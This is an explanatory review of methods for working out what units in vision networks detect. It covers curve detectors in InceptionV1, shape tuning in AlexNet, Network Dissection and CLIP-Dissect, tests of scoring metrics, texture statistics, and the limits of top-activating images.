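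Activations don't follow a bell curve, so 24 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active in 11% of cases and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*. Counting inactive cases as zero, the standard deviation is then about 0.46*m*, so an activation 24 standard deviations above average is about 11*m*. The probability of a higher activation is 0.11 × e⁻¹¹, or roughly one in 500,000. A dataset of over a million photographs, each with many positions, should still contain some activations this high. On these assumptions, the drawings are about as effective as the best photographs. Since the drawings contain no clock, wheel or other object, this is strong evidence that the curve itself causes the activation.

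The plots were triangular because a neuron responded to gentle curves only within a narrow range of orientations and to tighter curves within a wider one. The range widens because a tight arc turns through more directions over the same distance than a gentle one, so it is more likely to contain a piece at the neuron's preferred orientation, and a full circle contains every orientation.

An important control replaced the arc with two straight lines meeting at a corner, to test whether the neurons respond to anything with roughly the right outline. These angles activated the neurons less than curves did. Responses appeared when one line ran along the direction of the preferred curve and were strongest when the whole corner most resembled that curve. Rounding the corner in steps raised the maximum activation each time. Straight edges also produced partial responses in a narrow range of orientations.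 The neurons therefore respond in degrees, most strongly to curves, and separating curves from non-curves exactly would require an arbitrary threshold.

Filled shapes and coloured lines made little difference, which supports the idea that the neurons detect curves in general and fits with the team's photographs, in which lighting and colour seemed not to matter. However, Olah and colleagues note that the neurons respond somewhat more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, and when short lines cross it at right angles. The team calls the second effect "combing" and suggests several possible explanations, including the spokes of wheels, the marks around a clock face and a side effect of how the network computes curves. The grey-image index would measure the effect of colour.

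### Where the drawings can mislead

The same plots showed that the neurons are fragile. Changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the edge detectors of the second layer. They had varied only two properties, and a picture has many thousands of pixels, so many other small changes probably have large effects.

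If a researcher tests only one curve at each of 36 orientations, a gap in the tuning curve may come from the orientation or from how the program happened to place the pixels. Testing several slightly different drawings at each orientation would help to tell these apart. *IRIS*, which tests vision transformers on striped patterns, similarly draws each of its 36 angles with four stripe positions and five stripe widths, for 720 pictures in all, so the measured response to an angle need not depend on one picture.

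Drawn curves can also suggest the wrong description of a neuron when they match only parts of what it detects. The photographs that activate 4a:406, a neuron in the layer after 3b, show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, and the team concluded that it detects a tilted circle in three dimensions. Judged by drawn curves alone, it looks like an impure curve detector, because it responds to curves that face upwards and less clearly to curves at two other angles.

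The curve neurons in 3b can also be checked through their weights, without photographs or drawings. Olah and colleagues report that the positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same orientation are arranged along a curve. Early detectors at the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. A neuron with these weights adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer arc. But the team doesn't understand the purpose of many smaller weights, and they accept that some rare second stimulus may also activate the neurons.

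In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network by hand, setting its weights according to their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, and tested it on drawn curves. Its responses approximated those of the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations, which shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce most of the measured behaviour on drawings. The result is weaker evidence about photographs, because the handmade network performed poorly when colour and texture changed, and such changes have little effect on the original neurons.

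### Ten neurons or one continuous feature

To test the family claim, the team rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron and recorded the activations of all ten. As each photograph turned, the first neuron's activation fell while that of a neuron with a neighbouring orientation rose, and this pattern continued around the circle. The team repeated the measurement with drawn curves and plotted the responses around a circle. The plot had two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. The team suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

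Double-curve neurons would be polysemantic, so the curve detector family is less uniform than its ten best examples. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found directions across many neurons that respond to curves at some of the missing orientations.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues including Cammarata (2026) give a different account of the curve detector family. They looked for groups of directions that tend to be active together, and found a single group in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at every orientation. When they turned a drawn curve through a full circle, the activations within this group traced a closed loop. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation along the loop: one that repeats every 360 degrees (59%), one every 180 degrees (18%) and one every 120 degrees (12%).

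In the team's earlier plots, curve neurons in the third and fourth layers respond to their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to the opposite one. Fel and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond this way draw on the component that repeats every 180 degrees.

If this account is right, the network represents the orientation of a curve as a continuous quantity, and each of the ten neurons responds to one part of its range. The earlier results still hold, since 3b:379 does respond to curves at a particular angle. But the number of curve detectors would depend partly on how the network happens to divide the range, and the layer would also represent orientations that fall between the ones its neurons respond to most strongly.

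### Shapes from an experiment on monkeys

The OpenAI team began with photographs, then used drawings to test what they had seen. Neuroscientists usually have to begin with a fixed set of drawings because they can record from a living cell only briefly. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) applied the neuroscientists' procedure to AlexNet, and its results show what can go wrong when researchers begin with drawings.

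The test used 51 simple closed shapes, such as circles, teardrops and stars with rounded arms, at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 pictures. Pasupathy had used the same set in 2001 to study V4, a middle stage of form processing in the monkey's visual system. Many V4 cells respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left.

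A formula describes this kind of response. It assigns two numbers to each of a series of points along a shape's outline: the curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and the angle *a* of that point as seen from the centre of the shape. The predicted response to the shape is

*R* = *k* × max [ exp(−(*c* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−(*a* − *α*)² / 2*τ*²) ]

where *μ* and *α* are the preferred curvature and angle, *σ* and *τ* determine how quickly the response falls away from them, and *k* sets the scale. The maximum means that only the best-matching point on the outline counts. One unit in AlexNet's second layer, Conv2-113, had a preferred curvature of 1.0 and a preferred angle of 135 degrees, with *τ* = 23 degrees. For a shape with a sharp point at exactly 135 degrees, the expression in brackets is 1. If the only sharp point is at 180 degrees, it is exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)),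 or about 0.15, so the formula predicts a response about 15% as strong.

Pospisil and colleagues fitted this formula to the units of AlexNet and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The correlation was 0.78 for Conv2-113, close to the highest for any of the 109 V4 cells. Two controls suggest that the formula would not fit just any unit this well. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07, a value that 99% had exceeded before shuffling. In an AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network.

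A further test with the same drawings contradicted the conclusion that Conv2-113 detects sharp points at the upper left of an object. If the unit responds to a feature of the object's outline, its responses should rank the shapes in roughly the same order when they all move a short distance. After a shift of 13 pixels to the left, Conv2-113 still responded at 87% of its maximum strength overall, but different shapes activated it, and its responses to the individual shapes had almost no correlation with those at the centre.

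Pospisil and colleagues found the reason by running 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network. Conv2-113 responds most to lines at one particular angle, and shapes with a point at the upper left happen to have long edges at that angle in the right place. Another unit in the second layer, which also fitted the formula well, responded to the textures of a bedspread and a chair cushion as strongly as to the outlines of objects. The 362 shapes couldn't have revealed this because they are plain white on black, with no texture.

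The match was more convincing in the third to fifth layers, where responses also changed less when the shapes moved. Units there responded to photographs with similar outlines, but often of only a few kinds of object. One was most active for the rounded lower edges of dogs' paws, another for pointed tops such as wolves' ears and church steeples. Some detected circles, including one that responded mainly to the wheels of vehicles. These units respond to a shape, but the photographs that activate them most also share colours and textures, and the white drawings can't show how much these contribute to the response.

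Pospisil and colleagues measured part of this contribution by comparing each unit's strongest response to a photograph with its strongest response to a drawn shape. They used the ten units in each layer that best combined a good fit to the formula with stable responses under shifts. The best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the last, where each unit stands for an ImageNet category. The last layer's "red wolf" unit responds more to drawings with pointed tops than to most other shapes, which suggests that it uses the outline of the ears, but a white outline alone activates such category units only weakly.

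## Grids and textures: scoring units against borrowed labels

Textures are harder to draw than curves, because fur, lace or cracked mud cannot be described with a short list of numbers. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether a unit detects a texture by using photographs that other people had already labelled. They run the photographs through the network and measure how well the unit's activity matches each label. This gives the unit a name and a score, both of which depend on which labels the dataset contains.

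### Overlap between a unit and a label

*Network Dissection* introduced the best-known version of this method, also called network dissection. The method uses Broden, a dataset that combines five existing ones and has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels come with masks, which mark the pixels that show the labelled thing.

The procedure for one unit has four steps:

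1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture, and count the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both.

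The ratio in the last step is the intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 if the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if it is never active on them. The pixel counts are totals over all the relevant pictures, so each unit gets one score per label. Network Dissection calls a unit a detector of a label if the score exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, it names the unit after the label with the highest score.

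An example shows how low this threshold is. Suppose the texture photographs contain a million pixels, of which 40,000 are labelled "chequered", meaning that they belong to a grid of alternating squares. A unit is active on 5,000 pixels, and 2,000 of these are chequered. The union is 5,000 + 40,000 − 2,000 = 43,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000 / 43,000, or 0.047. The unit passes, although 60% of its active pixels lie outside the grids and it misses 95% of the chequered area.

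The bar is low partly because the threshold keeps the active area small. Even a unit active only on grids could score at most 5,000 / 40,000 = 0.125. A unit active on random pixels would overlap the grids on about 200 pixels and score 0.004. The unit in the example is therefore active on grids ten times as often as expected by chance. This is good evidence that it responds to grids, or to something that accompanies them, but does not show selectivity.

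The same threshold is also harder to meet for labels that cover more pixels. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. To score 0.04 for such a colour, a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels must have about 74% of its active area in that colour. If a colour covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, no such unit could pass. An average texture label covers about 2.5% of the texture photographs, so a unit with the same active area passes if about 23% of that area falls on the texture.

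The choice of pictures makes texture names even less precise. For each label, Network Dissection counts only the pictures that have some label of the same type, and Broden's texture labels all come from one collection of texture photographs. The score for "chequered" therefore excludes the unit's activity on street scenes, kitchens and portraits. A unit that is active mainly on faces could still be classed as a grid detector if no label for faces scored higher.

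### Where the texture and colour labels come from

The texture photographs come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues presented in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013). They started with 98 English words that earlier research on texture perception had identified. They dropped words such as "corrugated", which describes the shape of a surface, and "messy", which need not correspond to anything visible. They also merged words with similar meanings, such as "coiled" and "corkscrewed". This left 47 words, including chequered, striped, dotted, honeycombed, veined and zigzagged.

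For each word, Cimpoi and colleagues searched Google and Flickr for pictures, and paid online workers kept only those that a texture almost entirely filled. Three workers then voted on each remaining picture. After a final check by hand, the dataset had 120 pictures per word, or 5,640 in all.

Several words may fit one picture. Marble, for example, can be both veined and cracked. Asking workers about all 47 words for every picture would have cost too much, so Cimpoi and colleagues asked mainly about words that often occur with the one used to find the picture. They estimate that this found every fitting word for at least 75% of the pictures. For some of the others, a unit that correctly responds to cracks would lose points because nobody recorded the cracks.

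The labels apply to whole pictures, so the mask for "chequered" is the entire photograph. A unit that is active only at the corners of the squares covers little of this mask, so it scores lower than one that is active across the whole surface. The score also can't distinguish between detectors of corners, borders and the repeating pattern, because all three are active inside the mask. The first two detect shape rather than texture.

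In Broden, a program rather than an annotator labels each pixel's colour, using a model of how people name colours. The same program could label ImageNet images, so the colour part of Network Dissection doesn't really depend on borrowed labels.

Broden has no category for edges, curves or corners. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches something people understand but Broden lacks. Such a unit may also be given the wrong label, which is harder to notice than a low score. The OpenAI team that studied curve detectors in InceptionV1 found this in the layer containing those detectors. Many units that looked to them like curve or boundary detectors weakly matched other labels, often for objects that a network seems unlikely to recognise so early.

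Their example of a unit that matched "cat" but seemed to detect whiskers shows how this happens. Suppose cats cover 100,000 pixels in Broden and the unit is active on 5,000 pixels, all of them on whiskers. Every active pixel lies inside a cat mask, so the score for "cat" is 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05, which is enough to pass. The score is correct, because the unit is active on cats. But a unit that detected thin parallel lines would score just as high if most such lines in Broden were whiskers.

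### Names by layer, and how people judged them

*Network Dissection* examined every convolutional layer of two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205, a collection of photographs labelled by scene. In both networks, colours and textures were the most common names in the first two layers, and more objects and parts of objects appeared in the fifth. Other methods show a similar difference between early and late layers.

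The check against human judgement used the copy trained on scenes. People looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short phrases for it, and raters confirmed which phrases were valid. For each unit with a valid phrase, a second group of raters saw fifteen pictures with the active regions highlighted. They judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing whether it came from a person or from Network Dissection.

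*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by layer and type of label. The table gives the three most relevant types.

| Layer | Units with a valid human phrase | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrases approved | Network Dissection names approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
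| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection does worst in the first layer, where we would expect the simplest primitives. Raters approved 26% of its texture names there, against 68% of the human phrases for the same units. For colour names, the figures were 44% and 92%. The colour result is surprising, since a program can compute a pixel's colour quite accurately. The likely reason is that Broden lacks suitable categories. Many first-layer units detect edges, and the method can only name an edge detector after a colour or texture that its edges tend to border. *Network Dissection* gives much the same explanation, that Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of these units.

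Texture names did not become reliable in deeper layers either. Raters approved 39% to 58% of them in layers two to five, while approval of the human phrases for texture units rose to 96% in layer five. The comparison somewhat favours the human phrases, because it includes only units for which a human phrase had already passed.

One unit in the fourth layer shows why texture names are hard to settle. People called it a window detector, and Network Dissection called it "chequered". Both names fit, because a façade with rows of windows is a grid of light and dark rectangles. We could separate the names by showing the unit a chequered tablecloth and a single round window, since each fits only one name. The overlap score cannot separate them, because it uses texture photographs for "chequered" and other pictures for windows.

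Networks with unusual training give better evidence that the names capture something real. One copy of AlexNet had learned to colour black-and-white photographs, so it never received colour as input. *Network Dissection* found almost no colour detectors in it, as we would expect if the colour names were at least roughly right.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on scenes and compared the names of its fifth-layer units before and after. Of the 117 units they examined whose names had changed, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours. One unit went from white dogs to waterfalls. Perhaps such units detected a shape, texture or colour all along, and the object names reflected which objects had it in each set of photographs. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, for example by changing the colour of the waterfalls.

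### Are single units special?

Naming individual units is only useful if they are sensible things to name. A layer with 256 units represents each image position with 256 numbers, but 256 different weighted sums of those numbers could represent the position equally well. If random weighted sums matched Broden's labels as often as single units do, we would have no reason to study units in particular.

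*Network Dissection* tested this by rotating the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units while preserving every distance and angle between activation patterns. With two units, *r* for red and *g* for grids, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

*u* = (*r* + *g*) / √2 and *v* = (*g* − *r*) / √2

The first sum is high for red things and for grids, so it matches neither label well. The rotation loses no information, because *r* = (*u* − *v*) / √2 and *g* = (*u* + *v*) / √2. The next layer could undo it and give exactly the same answers as before.

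A random rotation of all 256 units reduced the number of different labels with at least one detector by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on ImageNet and ten times on one trained on scenes, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network on rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation, so its accuracy hardly depends on whether its units match labels.

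The experiment shows that units match human categories far better than random directions do, at least in this layer. It does not show that units are the best directions, since a carefully chosen direction might match a label better than any unit. It also provides little evidence about texture in early layers, because most of the labels in the fifth layer are objects and scenes.

The rotated layer also provided early evidence that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading. The pictures that most strongly activated one weighted sum of units consistently showed heads, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

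### Replacing the masks with CLIP

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and they limit the possible names to a fixed list. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no masks, only a list of words and a set of unlabelled photographs. It ranks the photographs by a unit's average activation and uses CLIP to match words to the top ones. Dorszewski and colleagues later applied this method to vision transformers.

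The score of a word *t* for a unit is

score = Σ log[1 + *m*(*x*) × (*p*(*t*|*x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

The sum runs over the photographs *x*. The probability *p*(*t*|*x*) is the one CLIP assigns to the word *t*, among all the words in the list, for that photograph. The weight *m*(*x*) is how strongly the photograph counts as an example of what activates the unit. It falls from 0.998 for the photograph with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. A photograph with a weight of exactly 1 would add log *p*(*t*|*x*) to the sum, and one with a weight of 0 adds nothing.

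If the weights were 1, a single photograph that did not fit a word at all would rule the word out, because log *p*(*t*|*x*) would be an enormous negative number. With these weights, which are just below 1, such a photograph can lower the score by at most 6.2 if it is the first and 3.5 if it is the hundredth.

The last term penalises words that fit many units. Here *p*(*t*) is the average fit of the word to the example photographs of all the units in the layer, and λ is 1. Suppose each unit has only one photograph, and CLIP gives "pattern" a probability of 0.30 for this unit and 0.20 for the average unit, while "chequered" gets 0.10 and 0.005. The scores are then log(0.30/0.20) = 0.4 for "pattern" and log(0.10/0.005) = 3.0 for "chequered". The method chooses "chequered", although CLIP gives "pattern" a higher probability for this unit's photograph.

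Oikarinen and Weng checked CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of ResNet-50, where each unit stands for an ImageNet category, so the right name is known. Using the 1,000 category names as its word list and ImageNet's validation photographs, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the units correctly, compared with 16% for a plain comparison of activations with CLIP's scores. On a network trained on scenes, with Broden's pictures and labels, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the units correctly and Network Dissection 44%. CLIP-Dissect took less than four minutes for five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

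None of these tests involves a unit that is known to detect a colour or a texture. For hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng had people look at a unit's top ten images and judge whether its name matched. Counting yes as 1, maybe as ½ and no as 0, the names averaged 0.815 in the first layer of ResNet-50 and 0.55 in the third of the five layers. In a larger survey, people rated names from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's names averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words 2.61, so the raters gave fairly high marks even to unrelated names.

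Oikarinen and Weng describe several cases where CLIP-Dissect failed to label simple visual features correctly, all from the first layer of a ResNet-152. It gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue, a mistake that human annotators also made, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. It missed the meaning of another unit entirely, because that unit is active on white backgrounds.

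The method makes such mistakes because CLIP scores whole photographs, without information about where in them the unit was active. Masks don't necessarily help. CLIP-Dissect named one early unit in ResNet-50 "snorkeling", while Network Dissection, which uses masks, named it "veined". MILAN, a model trained on human descriptions to caption units, described it as a detector of fluorescent blue and green objects. All three names probably fit many of the same underwater photographs. The grey-image index would show whether the unit's response depends on the blue.

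### Can CLIP certify a colour detector?

CLIP-Dissect assumes that CLIP matches words to the right images. For colour words, we can check this by testing CLIP on pictures whose colours are known. Arias and colleagues, who also studied CLIP's colour neurons, did this with 440,000 drawings, each showing a coloured shape on a plain background of another colour.

CLIP did well when both colours were vivid. Given only a list of colour words, it chose one of the two colours in the picture 99% of the time. It chose the object's colour in 83% of cases when the text mentioned the object, and the background's colour in 81% when the text mentioned the background.

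CLIP failed almost completely with white, grey and black. When the shape was one of these colours, CLIP named the background's colour instead. When a vivid shape lay on a white, grey or black background, CLIP usually named the shape's colour, and a text about the background led to the right colour in only about 5% of cases. This may explain why CLIP-Dissect missed the unit for white backgrounds. The top images for a unit that detects white will also contain other colours and objects, and CLIP will tend to name those.

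Written words also caused errors. When a colour word was printed in a different colour on a white background, CLIP chose the colour the word named in 81% of cases and the colour of the type in 17%. On a coloured background, it chose the colour of the type in 2%. Photographs from the internet often contain signs, labels and watermarks, so text in a unit's top images could affect the name the unit is given.

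These results come from one convolutional version of CLIP, and other versions may do better. They suggest that the name "red" or "green" is reasonable evidence that a unit's top images contain a lot of that colour. The absence of units named "white" or "grey" is no evidence that a network has no units for those colours. Even a correct colour name doesn't prove that a unit detects colour, as with the transformer neurons named "green". Researchers can measure and change colours without CLIP.

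For texture, however, no simple formula can determine whether a surface is woven or scaly. In *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, Wu, Timm and Maji (2020) collected detailed descriptions of texture photographs and tested models that connect language with images. The models captured some properties but failed on combinations, such as the colour of the dots in a dotted pattern. These models were older than CLIP, but a labeller with the same weakness could not distinguish a unit that responds to red dots from one that responds to dots on a red background.

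### Testing the scores themselves

Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and other methods use different scores. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used two simple checks to test which of 18 scores can distinguish a good description from a bad one.

Both checks start from a description that fits a unit and change its labels. The first removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, like "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The second doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad, like "animal" for the same unit. A sound score should fall in both cases, and it passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test.

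The invented "chequered" unit shows what can go wrong. The table applies both kinds of damage to its 40,000 labelled pixels.

| Labels | IoU | Share of active pixels that have the label | Share of labelled pixels that are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 40% | 5% |
| Half removed | 0.042 | 20% | 5% |
| Doubled at random | 0.026 | 42.5% | 2.7% |

The share of active pixels with the label rises slightly when we add random labels, so it cannot detect a description that is too broad. The share of labelled pixels that are active stays the same when we remove labels, so it cannot detect one that is too narrow. The IoU falls in both cases because it depends on both kinds of error. But with half the labels missing, the IoU is still 0.042, so the unit would pass the 0.04 threshold.

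Five of the 18 scores passed both checks: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines both kinds of error across all possible thresholds. The score that did worst with added labels was the share of a unit's top images that fit the description. It did not fall for any unit. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that people measure this share when they look at top images and say whether a name fits. Both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect used human checks of this kind, which could show that a name was wrong but not that it was too broad.

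The kind of score that CLIP-Dissect uses had inconclusive results. It passed with some settings and failed with others. On real units, the score fell in only 59% of cases when the labels were too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function is known, mostly from final layers, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Out of a perfect 1, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the type of score used in CLIP-Dissect 0.80 and the share of top images 0.67. They suggest that correlation does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU uses only whether each activation is above a threshold. For a unit like the curve neuron 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases, a threshold at the top 0.5% would ignore more than 95% of its activity.

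The two checks set a minimum standard. They assume that the labels are right, so a score that passes both can still match a whisker detector to "cat" if nobody has labelled the whiskers. They also don't test which property causes a unit to respond. If every chequered surface in a dataset were also black and white, and vice versa, "chequered" and "black and white" would have the same labels, so every score would be the same for both.

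### Texture in whole layers, compared with human categories

A network may represent textures in a way that no single unit shows. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed in 1962 that people tell textures apart by their statistics. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, give a later form of his hypothesis, which says that there is some list of measurements *φ*₁ to *φ*ₖ such that two textures look the same to people exactly when every measurement has the same average for both. The exact position of each thread or pebble then makes no difference.

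Zhang and colleagues use this idea to build a texture classifier. They set its initial weights to compute known image statistics, then limit how far training can move the weights. Because the features start with a known meaning, they need less naming afterwards. With ordinary training, researchers have to find out whether the network has learned useful texture statistics.

One common way to extract such statistics is the Gram matrix, which records how often each pair of units in a layer is active in the same places. Its entry for units *i* and *j* is

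*G*ᵢⱼ = *F*ᵢ₁*F*ⱼ₁ + *F*ᵢ₂*F*ⱼ₂ + … + *F*ᵢₘ*F*ⱼₘ

where *F*ᵢ₁ is the activation of unit *i* at the first of *m* positions, and so on. Suppose a unit for red has activations 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions. If a unit for dots also has 1, 0, 1, 0, their entry is 2, and the texture has red dots. If the dot unit has 0, 1, 0, 1, the entry is 0, because the dots and the red are in different places. Both textures contain the same amount of red and the same number of dots, so only the combination distinguishes them.

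de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested how well Gram matrices match human texture categories. They took twelve convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet, and computed the matrices for all 5,640 pictures of the Describable Textures Dataset at five depths. A program then sorted the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices, without seeing the labels.

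They measured the agreement between these groups and the 47 texture words as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a picture's group reduces uncertainty about its word. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best layer of any network gave about 2.7 bits, so someone who knew only the group would still be about as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely words instead of 47.

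The networks therefore capture a good part of the human categories without any training on them, but far from all. The figure probably understates what the layers contain, because sorting by overall similarity gives weight to every difference between two matrices, including differences in colour or brightness that the texture words don't describe. A classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more. The scoring also counts only one word per picture as correct, even where people would accept several. De Paolis and colleagues ran no new experiment with people, so "human perception" here means the labels from 2013.

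De Paolis and colleagues also asked whether networks that resemble the brain more closely represent textures better. They measured resemblance with Brain-Score, which combines tests of how well a network predicts the responses of brain cells and human behaviour in object recognition. Its correlations with texture agreement ranged from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that these networks lack. But with only twelve networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

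In most of the networks, agreement with the texture words was highest in the deepest layer tested. Network Dissection found the opposite trend for single units in the AlexNet trained on scenes, where the number of texture units fell from 72 in the fourth layer to 23 in the fifth. The two results are compatible if deep layers represent textures through combinations of units that individually respond to objects or parts of objects. Counting texture units would then miss much of the texture information in those layers.

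## Top-activating images: what they show and what they miss

The most common way to find out what a unit detects is to run a large set of photographs through the network, pick the nine or so that activate the unit most, and name what they have in common. This method is quick, needs no labels and works on any network. CLIP-Dissect automates it. But nine photographs are about 0.0007% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and they all come from the top of the unit's activation range.

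If we drew nine photographs at random from all those that activate a unit, and every one showed something red, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 72% of the activating photographs show something red. If the share were smaller, we would get nine red ones in a row less than 5% of the time. We cannot draw that conclusion from the nine photographs that activate the unit most strongly, because they are not a random sample.

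### Where the check can fail

The property that a unit's top-activating images share may only be correlated with the one the unit responds to. If the top nine photographs all show strawberries, the unit could be responding to red, to roundness or to seeds. Suppose it responds only to the pattern of seeds, and 95% of strawberry photographs show ripe fruit. The chance that all nine are red is then 0.95⁹, or 63%. If the unit had nothing to do with strawberries or red, and a tenth of all photographs contained red, the chance would be one in a billion. The nine photographs therefore rule out coincidence but hardly help to tell whether the unit responds to red or to seeds. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so they would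 also fit a unit that detects beaks, claws or blue sky.

Weaker activations may have causes that the top-activating images don't show. The curve neuron 3b:379 responds most strongly to clear curves, but much of its weaker activity comes from crops in which a person saw no suitable curve. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise the same worry about feature visualizations.

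The dataset also limits which images can appear. A unit that responds to any spiral will look like a snail detector if the clearest spirals in the dataset are snail shells. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but sentences from another collection of text suggested a different concept for the same neuron.

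The top-activating images also depend on the size of the dataset. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) searched for the photographs that most activated a computer model of a monkey's V4 neuron. Each time they multiplied the number of photographs by a fixed factor, the highest response rose by the same amount. It took a million photographs for the top ones to resemble those from a collection of 30 million. By this standard, ImageNet's training set is about large enough, but the 50,000-image validation set that Borowski and colleagues used is too small. This result comes from a single model neuron, so other neurons may need more or fewer photographs.

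Finally, researchers choose which features to show and what to call them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed people sets of 100 artificial images that strongly activated a unit in AlexNet and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For 4.3% of the 256 units in the fifth layer, at least 80% of the answers were yes. That is about eleven units, which is enough to fill a figure. The percentage doesn't cover units that respond to a colour, shape or texture, because the researchers told people to answer no if the images shared only one of those.

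The name given to a unit can also vary with the naming method. People described one of these fifth-layer units as "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the image category that activated it most on average was "monitor".

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

A good description of a unit should help people predict its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns this idea into a measure called explanation utility:

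utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Borowski and colleagues had already run such an experiment on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

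In the first experiment, ten participants answered 92% of questions correctly when the example images were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualizations. Without examples, participants did little better than chance, which is 50%. Photographs therefore improved accuracy by around 40 percentage points and visualizations by around 30. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster, on average, with photographs.

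A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples. With only the most activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for visualizations. With nine images from each end of the activation range, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others, so the task seems to depend on ordinary visual comparison.

The first experiment also compared randomly chosen units with units hand-picked as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant. Borowski and colleagues conclude that selection is a minor problem, but with ten participants they could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also did not have to name the units, so the experiment does not test whether authors choose the right names.

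Participants can match pictures by their general appearance without knowing which property the unit detects, so their high accuracy doesn't show that they can distinguish that property from others that occur with it. If a unit responds to seeds and all its top photographs show strawberries, a participant who thinks it detects red will still choose the strawberry over a photograph of a bridge. Borowski and colleagues note that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

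### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with more than 1,900 crowd workers and 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet alone and others on 400 million captioned images.
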